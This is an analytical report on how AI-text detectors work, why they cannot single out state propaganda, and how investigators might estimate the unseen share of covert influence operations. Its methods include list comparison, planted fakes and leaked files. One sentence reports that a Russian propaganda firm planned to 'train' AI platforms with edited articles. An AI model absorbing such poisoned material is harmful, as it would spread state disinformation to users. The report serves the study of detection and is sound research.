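Google's claim that its search results are 99% free of spam doesn't measure how many spam sites get through. If it means that 1% of searches turn up spam, that is still more than 50 billion searches a year, because Google handles more than 5 trillion. The figure is also an average dominated by common searches. Results for "weather" or the name of a bank could be almost free of spam while results in a data void are full of it. Google can count only the spam it recognises, so a site that fools its systems may count as a good result.

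### How a detector recognises machine writing

AI-text detectors look for statistical habits that distinguish a model's writing from a person's. The simplest kind measures how predictable a text is. A language model reads it one word at a time and estimates how likely each word was, given the words before it. The detector then calculates the text's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*)

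Here *N* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave word *i*. If the model gave every word a one-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing usually has a lower perplexity than a person's. When GPTZero launched in 2023, it used perplexity and a measure of how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence.

Predictable wording alone is not a very reliable sign of machine writing, because people also write predictably when they use simple vocabulary or follow a formula. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven early detectors on essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% as machine-written. This is a serious defect for examining foreign propaganda, because much of it comes from people writing in a second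 language.

Newer detectors learn the differences from examples. Pangram's developers collected a large set of human-written documents and had language models write a counterpart to each, similar in subject and length. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart, looked for human documents that it mislabeled as AI-written, and trained it again with more examples of that kind. Because each pair covers the same subject, the network has to learn from the style. GPTZero has also moved to trained models.

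A detector of this type gives each text a score, and its user sets the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but lets more machine writing through. A single accuracy figure is therefore not very informative. The false positive rate (the share of human texts that the detector flags) and the false negative rate (the share of machine texts that it misses) are more useful.

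### How accurate the best detectors are

The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary English text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an open-source detector. They used nearly 2,000 passages written by people, including news articles, blog posts and product reviews, and equivalents written by four language models. All three commercial detectors beat the open-source one. Pangram almost never misclassified longer passages, whether human or machine-written, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5% without missing much more machine writing.

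People who often use ChatGPT for writing can detect AI-generated text about as well as software can. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked five such people to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong about only one. This supports NewsGuard's method of using Pangram to flag sites and having analysts check the flagged sites.

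Results for a whole site are also more reliable than results for a single page. GPTZero flagged 11 of 12 Hanover Institute reports with high confidence. If a detector wrongly flags one in 100 human-written articles, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of that many false alarms is negligible. Mistakes about one site are not fully independent, because a writer whose style causes one false alarm will probably cause others, but a dozen articles are still much better evidence than one.

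These tests don't fully represent the material in known influence operations. Jabarian and Imas used popular hosted models, whereas CopyCop's operators use altered versions of Llama 3. LKM Company published in about 20 languages. More importantly, a detector cannot identify propaganda copied from human writers. The Pravda network's millions of articles are mostly copies, as were most of those on the Burke Institute's website. Even an excellent detector could correctly classify much of this as human writing.

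### How much of the web a machine wrote

Estimates of the machine-written share of new web pages are high but inconsistent. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The share it classified as AI-written rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and levelled off at about half in late 2024.

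Graphite's tests gave the detector a false positive rate of 4.2% and a false negative rate of 0.6%, which makes it possible to correct the estimate. If *m* is the true AI share, the detector should flag

0.994 × *m* + 0.042 × (1 − *m*)

of all articles. If it flagged 50%, *m* is about 48%, so detector errors make little difference. The choice of articles may matter more, since some publishers that employ journalists block Common Crawl, and leaving them out would make the AI share look too high.

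Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, examined 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025. It found some AI-generated text on 74% of them, but classified most pages as a mixture and only 2.5% as entirely machine-written. These results may be compatible with Graphite's estimate, because a page that is 60% machine-written could count as AI in Graphite's study and as mixed in Ahrefs's.

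Respectable publishers contribute to these totals. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from American newspapers and estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9% of them. Pangram's founders co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent test of the detector. Still, anyone searching for propaganda among machine-written news would have to sort through many articles from real newspapers.

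### Why a detector can't pick out propaganda

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million new pages appear in a month. AI wrote half of them, and 5,000 of those belong to covert state operations. An investigator runs a detector that catches 99% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written ones.

| Type of page | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written for a covert state operation | 5,000 | 4,950 |
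| Other machine-written | 4,995,000 | 4,945,050 |
| Written by people | 5,000,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 4,975,000 |

The detector has performed extremely well, but only about one flagged page in 1,000 belongs to a state. The rest are mostly product descriptions, recipes, company blogs and content farms. A perfect detector would hardly improve this ratio, because it would flag 5 million pages, of which 5,000 would be the state's. The detector identifies pages written by AI, but the investigator needs to know whether a state is behind them.

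Without the detector, one in every 2,000 pages the investigator checked would belong to the state. The detector only doubles those odds, because it can discard just the half of the web that humans wrote. If machines wrote only 5% of pages, the same detector would flag 542,500, and about one in 110 of those would belong to the state. So the more businesses and newspapers use AI, the less a detector helps find propaganda, even if its accuracy stays the same.

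The investigator could look only at flagged pages about politics. Suppose these are 2% of all flagged pages, or 99,500, and that a fifth of the state's flagged pages are political because the others are there to make its sites look real. About one in 100 of the political pages would then belong to the state. But the investigator would miss four fifths of the state's flagged pages, and reading all 99,500 political pages at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Even then, the investigator might not know who paid for any of them.

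Detectors are more useful once investigators have found a suspicious network by other means. Investigators can then use them to estimate how much of the network's text was machine-generated and when its operators started using a model. Researchers did this for DC Weekly, helped by model-written notes left in the articles.

### What connects a site to its sponsor

All the networks in Meta's report used AI, but Meta found them through account behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. TikTok also looks for shared devices, false locations and accounts that work together, partly because influence operations often post content that ordinary users would be allowed to post. Investigators look for similar traces when they examine websites.

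| Evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting and registration | LKM's 70 or so news sites, which shared hosting | The same operator runs the sites |
| Synchronised posting | LKM's articles on Congo, which appeared within three minutes of each other | The same system publishes on them |
| Payment records | Piro's filings, and the proof of payment that a Russian officer sent to John Mark Dougan | Who funded the work |
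| Leaked files | The Social Design Agency's plans | Who ordered the work and why, if the files are genuine |

Hosting records and posting times usually lead to the operator but not the client, as in the LKM case. Commercial spammers also put hundreds of sites on the same servers and publish on a schedule, so neither pattern indicates that a network is political.

Platforms have some payment records because covert operations buy ads. Meta knows that the Burke Institute's operators spent about $6,400 on ads, partly in Guatemalan quetzales. It doesn't report who ultimately provided the money, and operators can pay through intermediaries.

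Several weak clues can be convincing together. Meta connected Doppelgänger to a newer campaign by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, partly because both had hired the same contractor and redirected web links in similar ways. Meta also suspects that some people behind another Russian network once had ties to the IRA, which closed in 2023. Connections like these depend on records from earlier investigations, so they become harder to make when research groups close and their staff leave.

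This work is much slower than running a detector. TikTok describes its investigations as resource-intensive and removes accounts only when its staff are highly confident. A platform can delete a million fake accounts a day automatically, but it needs specialists to establish that six accounts in Kazakhstan belong to an influence operation. The number of specialists that companies employ therefore partly limits how many operations they attribute to states.

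### What a farm's months online can show

According to the survival version of the argument, content farms stay online for months, so a state network could remain undetected for as long. Whether that follows depends on how often detection leads to removal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month there is a 20% chance that somebody notices a given farm, and that 5% of these sightings lead to its removal. The farm's chance of removal is then 1% a month. After a year, 89% of such farms are still online (0.99¹²), but only 7% have gone unnoticed (0.8¹²). Somebody has noticed about 92% of the survivors, so survival would be poor evidence that a farm had stayed secret.

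The real chances are unknown, but removal is probably rare for websites, since neither NewsGuard nor Google can take one offline.

A farm's continued presence in Google Discover is more informative, because Google can remove it from there without anyone else's help. If a site keeps appearing in Discover for six months, Google has either missed it or chosen not to act. A state running a site that looked and behaved the same way could reasonably expect similar treatment, so the farm's time in Discover is useful evidence of how long a state might keep its readers.

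The lifespan of commercial farms can suggest how long a disguised state site might stay in search results, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone would discover the state's role. Farm owners seldom attract the people who look for state operations, such as Meta's investigators or Recorded Future's analysts, and a state network has to avoid them as well as the spam filters. The lifespan of commercial farms therefore gives no figure for *d*, the share of a state's covert pages that someone finds and attributes to that state.

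## How much goes unseen: methods for estimating it

Estimating the detection rate, *d*, requires some information about unreported operations. Researchers could get it by comparing lists that different investigators compiled independently, by planting fake activity and seeing how much a platform catches, or by checking an operator's leaked files against what outsiders had already found.

### Comparing independent lists

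Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If nearly all of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds few other fish. This is called capture-recapture, and it works with lists as well as fish. If one list has *n*₁ entries, another has *n*₂ and they share *m*, the estimated total is

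*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company knows of 60 covert influence operations, a group of outside researchers knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the company's 60, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all operations, the total is 200 (40 ÷ 0.2). Together the lists contain 88 different operations (60 + 40 − 12), so 112 would remain unseen, and the combined detection rate would be 44%.

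The calculation is easy, but its conditions are demanding. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that applied the method to two medical databases, lists several of them. Both lists must use the same definition and cover the same place and period, the analyst must recognise every shared case, and neither list may depend on the other. Lists of influence operations would break most of these rules, with different effects on the invented example:

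| What goes wrong | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 |
| The researchers know six of the 12 shared operations only from the company's tips | 200 | 340 |
| The analyst overlooks four of the 12 matches because the lists use different names | 300 | 200 |
| Another 150 operations exist that neither group could ever have found | 200 | 350 |

In the second row, the researchers would have found only 34 operations without the tips, six of them also on the company's list, so the estimated total would be 60 × 34 ÷ 6 = 340. Tips therefore make the lists look more complete than they are. Such tips are common in this field. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operation, and DFRLab gave Google some of the domains that Google blocked.

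In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied the same problem in estimates of drug use, where the police refer people they arrest to treatment. In one simulation with a true total of 200,000, a model that ignored such referrals gave 154,400. But referrals don't always lower the estimate. In another simulation, where the lists were also related in other ways, the standard method of choosing a model gave 306,500.

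Adding a third list doesn't necessarily help. Jones and colleagues had three lists for England, which together contained 192,551 people with drug problems. Four statistical models fitted these data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowledge of how the lists were related could help analysts choose between them. Jones and colleagues recommend recording who referred each case and when, so that analysts can remove the referrals. AI companies and platforms already credit some tips in their reports. If they credited every tip, their lists would be much more useful for such estimates.

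Matching entries between lists is also difficult. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared two public databases of hacking groups, which often use different names for the same group. The databases shared 522 web addresses of source reports, but only 80 downloaded reports were identical files. Using 80 rather than 522 as the overlap in the formula would make the estimated total more than six times as large. Influence operations have the same problem. For example, CopyCop and Storm-1516 are two companies' names for one operation.

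Operations also differ in how easy they are to find. A careless one tends to end up on both lists and a careful one on neither, which raises *m* and lowers the estimate. Estimates of the web's size suggest how large this error can be. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) describes a 1998 study that estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. A later analysis of the same data allowed for some pages being easier to find than others and produced an estimate about 2.5 times as large. Even this correction can't account for operations that neither group could have found, such as one that runs its own model and works only in private chats.

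### What the AI companies' lists would give

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the closest thing to two lists of AI-enabled influence operations, with nine cases from Anthropic and seven from OpenAI in 2026. The Kenyan case is the only one that both companies are known to have been aware of. If it is among OpenAI's seven, the formula gives an estimate of 9 × 7 ÷ 1, or 63 operations.

That number is unusable because the one match came from a tip. Without that match, *m* is zero and the formula gives no answer. Matching organisations instead of operations might add Politology as a second match, since it ran Anthropic's radio case and may have run OpenAI's Dark Clark. With two matches, the estimated total falls to about 32.

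An operator who is happy with Claude may never open a ChatGPT account, which would keep the overlap small and make the estimate too high. Tips increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the estimate isn't a reliable minimum.

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to count covert influence operations. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) proposes using the formula to estimate how many people a false story reaches, and warns that two methods of tracing a story may not be independent. In *Estimating the Bot Population on Twitter via Random Walk Based Sampling*, Fukuda, Nakajima and Shudo (2022) estimated the number of automated accounts by following connections between users and sampling the accounts they reached. Researchers have no equivalent network of covert operations to sample.

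The closest applied example comes from phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two sets of phishing reports over 80 days. The reports covered about 40% of the scams but 80% of the blocks of internet addresses the scammers used. Both figures describe the same criminals, so a detection rate means little unless readers know what was counted. Investigators might likewise know most of the organisations that run covert operations but only a small share of the pages those organisations publish.

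### Two lists of content farms

NewsGuard and Jean-Marc Manach keep long lists of content farms and compile them in different ways, so the lists seem well suited to the method. NewsGuard's list had 3,006 sites in March 2026. Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*, reported that Manach's had more than 8,300 French sites in November 2025, plus 300 in English and 150 in German.

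Manach keeps his full list secret, so nobody else can work out how many sites it shares with NewsGuard's. But NewsGuard's list has only 3,006 sites, so it must be missing at least 5,294 of the 8,300 on Manach's French list, or about 64%.

| Sites on both lists (hypothetical) | Share of Manach's French sites that NewsGuard missed | Estimated total from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3,006 | 64% | 8,300 |
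| 1,500 | 82% | 16,600 |
| 500 | 94% | 49,900 |

The first row is the most favourable to NewsGuard, but it is the least plausible because NewsGuard's list covers many languages. It would also mean that Manach had found every farm.

These figures illustrate NewsGuard's detection rate but don't measure it. NewsGuard leaves out sites that clearly disclose their use of AI, while Manach may include them. NewsGuard also lists propaganda sites, which someone investigating Google Discover might never come across. If its analysts never looked for a French site, the site's absence from the list isn't a failure of their detector. The dates also differ, and because NewsGuard's list was shorter in November than in March, a same-day comparison would probably make its coverage look worse.

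Still, the 64% suggests that a company that sells a list of content farms can leave out most of those that one journalist finds. An analyst looking for state networks that resemble farms may therefore have only a small part of what others already know if they rely on one organisation's list. The figure doesn't show how many farms are missing from both lists.

The two owners could learn more by comparing their lists in private and publishing only the overlap, by language and month. NewsGuard could also learn something without Manach's help. Paris and colleagues estimate how much of the web one archive covers by comparing its own repeated crawls. If each crawl captures a share *c* of the available pages, and a share *α* of pages survives from one year to the next, then the share of one crawl's pages that reappear after *t* years should be about

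*c* × *α*ᵗ

Extending this curve back to *t* = 0 gives *c*. For 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021, *c* was 46% and *α* was 73%, so about a third of the pages in one crawl should reappear a year later.

NewsGuard could do the same by searching for farms every six months without consulting its existing list. A normal list would not work because it keeps old entries, so successive versions overlap almost completely. The estimate would also cover only farms that NewsGuard's method can find, leaving out sites in languages it never searches.

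### Planting fakes and counting what survives

A planted test avoids the problem of the unknown total, because the researchers create or buy the fakes and know how many there are. The most thorough recent example is NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026). In autumn 2025, the researchers registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. They then paid ten commercial sellers for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them.

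In a separate test, they ran advertisements from fake accounts on five platforms and bought comments on them. The advertisements cost €130 and got 206,234 views, and the 17,442 comments cost €121.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks | Ordered comments on adverts that appeared within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | Not tested |
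| X | 82% | 43% | About 25% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 21% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 340% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 0% |

The study gives two different figures for the engagement left on TikTok, but with either one, the platforms' ranking depends heavily on what the researchers measured. TikTok blocked all the comments on advertisements but removed only 4% of the fake accounts. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts, but all the engagement they had delivered stayed online.

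The last column is the hardest to interpret. Instagram's 340% means that sellers delivered more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered, so it can't be a detection rate. TikTok's 0% might mean that the platform blocked every comment, or that the sellers took the money and posted nothing. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slow or incomplete delivery as a sign of good defences, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the sellers were unreliable.

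On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. We can't assume that they catch the same share of covert influence operations. Sellers use the same accounts for many customers, most of whom promote things like cryptocurrency scams, and thousands of accounts liking posts on demand leave an obvious pattern. A state's fake newspaper may be harder to detect because it may have only one customer and publish a few articles a day.

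The 28 accounts that published the posts more closely resemble those in a covert operation, because each had an invented owner and its own content. Two months after the test began, Bluesky had removed all four of its accounts and X had removed two of its four. The study mentions no removals on the other five platforms. If there were none, 22 of the 28 accounts (79%) were still up. But the sample is tiny, and two months is a short time for a propaganda outlet to last.

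The researchers also reported a sample of the surviving fake accounts to the platforms. None of the platforms removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. When the researchers showed TikTok some of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from only those posts.

*Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) tested whether AI-run accounts can get onto platforms at all. Bots using GPT-4 logged in and posted on all eight platforms tested, including LinkedIn and Reddit. This measures the barriers to entry, not the chance that someone would discover an account after months of activity.

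Planting test websites would address the question about states more directly, and security researchers have already built a similar test for phishing. *Scam Pandemic* (2021) describes PhishFarm, a system that sets up harmless copies of phishing sites, reports them to the organisations that keep blocklists and records how long each organisation takes to respond. Researchers could set up fake local newspaper sites in the same way and see whether Google, NewsGuard or a research group noticed them.

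Such a test would be hard to run well. Fake newspapers that published political falsehoods might mislead real people, while harmless articles about gardening would test only the detection of spam. The researchers would also need many sites. If they planted 50 and somebody noticed 18, the measured detection rate would be 36%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 51%.

### Checking leaks against what outsiders knew

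A leak of an operator's own records can reveal work that nobody had noticed. Researchers have had two chances to use this method on the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow propaganda firm, with a leak of more than 3,000 files in 2024 and the smaller one in 2026.

Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) made the best comparison in *Influence by Design*. They searched for 452 cartoons from the 2024 leak in 6,220 Facebook ads that researchers had separately identified as part of Doppelgänger, the SDA's campaign of imitation news sites. Their software, which recognised images even with an added border or slight changes, found 76 of the cartoons in 360 of the ads.

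So outsiders had already collected at least 17% of the leaked cartoons. The true detection rate is higher, possibly much higher, for two reasons. First, the SDA probably didn't use all 452 cartoons in Facebook ads in the countries and months that the researchers covered. Some may never have been published, and others may have appeared only on Telegram or in the United States, which the study excluded. Second, some of the ads that researchers had found lacked usable images.

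Only 6% of the ads used a leaked cartoon, so the outsiders also had many ads that the cartoon files alone would not have revealed. Meta deletes these ads from its public library after a year, so comparing them with the leaked cartoons was possible only because two research groups had kept their own copies.

### What contractors tell their clients

Text and plans are harder to check than cartoons, and the SDA had a reason to exaggerate them to the Russian Presidential Administration, which supervised its work. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) examines the 2024 files and concludes that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. The SDA had even used the countermeasures taken against it to its advantage.

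Bouchaud and colleagues found that the SDA followed press coverage and researchers' reports to judge how well the campaign was doing. If the agency took exposure as evidence of success, it had less reason to hide than an intelligence officer does. Its operations were then probably detected at a higher rate than those of more discreet operators, and it would be unsafe to apply that rate to them.

The estimated detection rate depends heavily on whether the contractor is telling the truth about its 200,000 pages for Germany. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* reports that the SDA also planned to "train" six AI platforms a month with its edited articles. Suppose outsiders had found all 10,000 of the SDA's other pages but none of the German ones. The detection rate would be 100% if the German pages were invented, but under 5% if they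 exist.

Outsiders have confirmed that many of the websites in the 2026 files exist. UNITED24 Media describes the site of an invented think tank, the World Center for Strategic Studies, which rewrites reputable articles and changes their conclusions. But finding a site with the help of a leak doesn't show that anyone would have found it otherwise, so these sites can't count as independent detections.

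A planning document is even weaker evidence, because a proposed operation that matches no known activity may have stayed hidden or never started. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, a translation of one of the leaked files, describes what the agency proposed to do in Europe and Armenia.

### Operations and sponsors

Outsiders had done fairly well at finding the SDA's larger campaigns. Researchers had followed Doppelgänger since 2022, and EU DisinfoLab keeps an archive that also covers related operations by the SDA and Struktura, another Russian company. In November 2024 Recorded Future (2024) exposed another SDA campaign, Operation Undercut, which had been active since at least December 2023. The delay was about 11 months, though the investigators may have noticed the campaign some time before they published.

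The leaks added more about who was responsible. VSquare reports on a provocation for which a Serbian court had already convicted three men. The court said only that Russian intelligence had directed them, while the leaked files pointed to the SDA and the Presidential Administration. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* reports that the 2026 files also link the Presidential Administration to Storm-1516, an operation researchers had known about for years.

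This suggests that attribution lags behind discovery, at least for Russia, so a leak can raise *d* without revealing any new operations.

Leaks aren't random samples of covert activity either. They come from organisations with poor security, and the person who leaks the files can decide what to leave out. Thomas Rid told Lawfare that information about American victims seemed to have been removed from the 2024 files. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that an American intelligence agency might be the source. If somebody did remove the information, a comparison based on those files couldn't show how well investigators detect operations aimed at the United States.

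### What range the evidence supports

The three methods don't support a numerical range for the unseen share of state activity, because the available percentages measure different things. NewsGuard lists at most 36% of one journalist's French farms, platforms removed between 4% and 96% of the accounts in StratCom's test, and researchers had collected at least 17% of the SDA's leaked cartoons. Averaging these figures, or using the lowest and highest as bounds, would not produce a valid estimate.

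The evidence rules out a detection rate of 100%, because the leaks revealed state involvement that no outsider had established. In the earlier example of a government with 2,000 attributed pages, this rules out only the row with no unseen pages. The government's real output could still be 4,000 pages a month or 200,000.

Counting whole operations gives a slightly better picture for Russia. Several groups have watched its best-known contractors for years and found campaigns such as Doppelgänger and Undercut without a leak. These groups seem unlikely to have missed nearly all of the SDA's major campaigns. There is no comparable check for most other governments, which attract fewer investigators and have had fewer leaks.

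Recent activity is probably the least visible, because discovery takes time. OODA Loop's *The Stanford Internet Observatory and Covert Influence Operations* describes data from Twitter and Meta on a series of pro-Western campaigns that ran over almost five years, though no single campaign necessarily lasted that long. If a typical operation takes a year to come to light, a list published in December will miss most of those that started that summer. A low count for 2026 may therefore rise a great deal by 2028 as more of that year's operations are discovered.

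### Content farms as a test population

Commercial farms can help to measure how well detectors work, because there are thousands of them and investigators can confirm many without a leak. The main requirement is that the detector being tested played no part in compiling the list of confirmed farms, since otherwise the test is circular. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) had to assume that Twitter had identified every coordinated account on the topics it studied. If a detector found a real operation that Twitter had missed, it would count as a false positive.

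Manach's list would be a good test for NewsGuard's system because he doesn't use automatic detectors, while NewsGuard relies on Pangram to flag sites. Researchers could run Pangram on a random sample of sites from his list and count how many it flags. The sample should include copied articles, small sites and several languages so that it resembles propaganda more closely.

A test should also check sites that the detector has cleared. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a study of troll accounts on Reddit, manually checked 20 accounts that its software had not flagged. Two looked like trolls, so the study reported a false negative rate of 10%. But that 10% is the share of cleared accounts that are trolls, while the false negative rate is the share of trolls that the software cleared. If the software flagged 1,000 trolls and cleared 20,000 accounts, and 10% of the cleared accounts were trolls, it would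 have missed 2,000 of 3,000 trolls, or two thirds. With only 20 accounts checked, the share of cleared accounts that are trolls could plausibly be anything from 1% to 32%.

Covert state websites are too rare for random checks to be practical. In the earlier example, one new page in 2,000 belonged to a state, so a random sample of 1,000 pages would probably include none. Random checks are practical for commercial farms because they are much more common.

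Researchers can use farms to measure the chance that somebody notices a site of a certain kind, but this is only part of the detection rate, *d*. Let *a* be the share of a state's covert pages that somebody notices, and *b* the share of those that somebody correctly attributes to the state. Then *d* = *a* × *b*. If a test on farms suggested that *a* was 36%, and investigators could correctly attribute a quarter of what they noticed, *d* would be 9%.

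Farms can't be used to estimate *b* because they have no state sponsor to identify. The estimate of *a* from farms is most useful for networks like CopyCop, whose reserve sites closely resemble ordinary farms.

Measuring *b* would require sites with a known government client. The Hanover Institute and Clock Tower X's websites might work, because their operators disclose that they work for Israel. Researchers could copy such sites, remove the disclosure and ask investigators to identify the client. The investigators would probably do better than against a real covert operation, since a firm that intends to name its client has no reason to hide the other clues.
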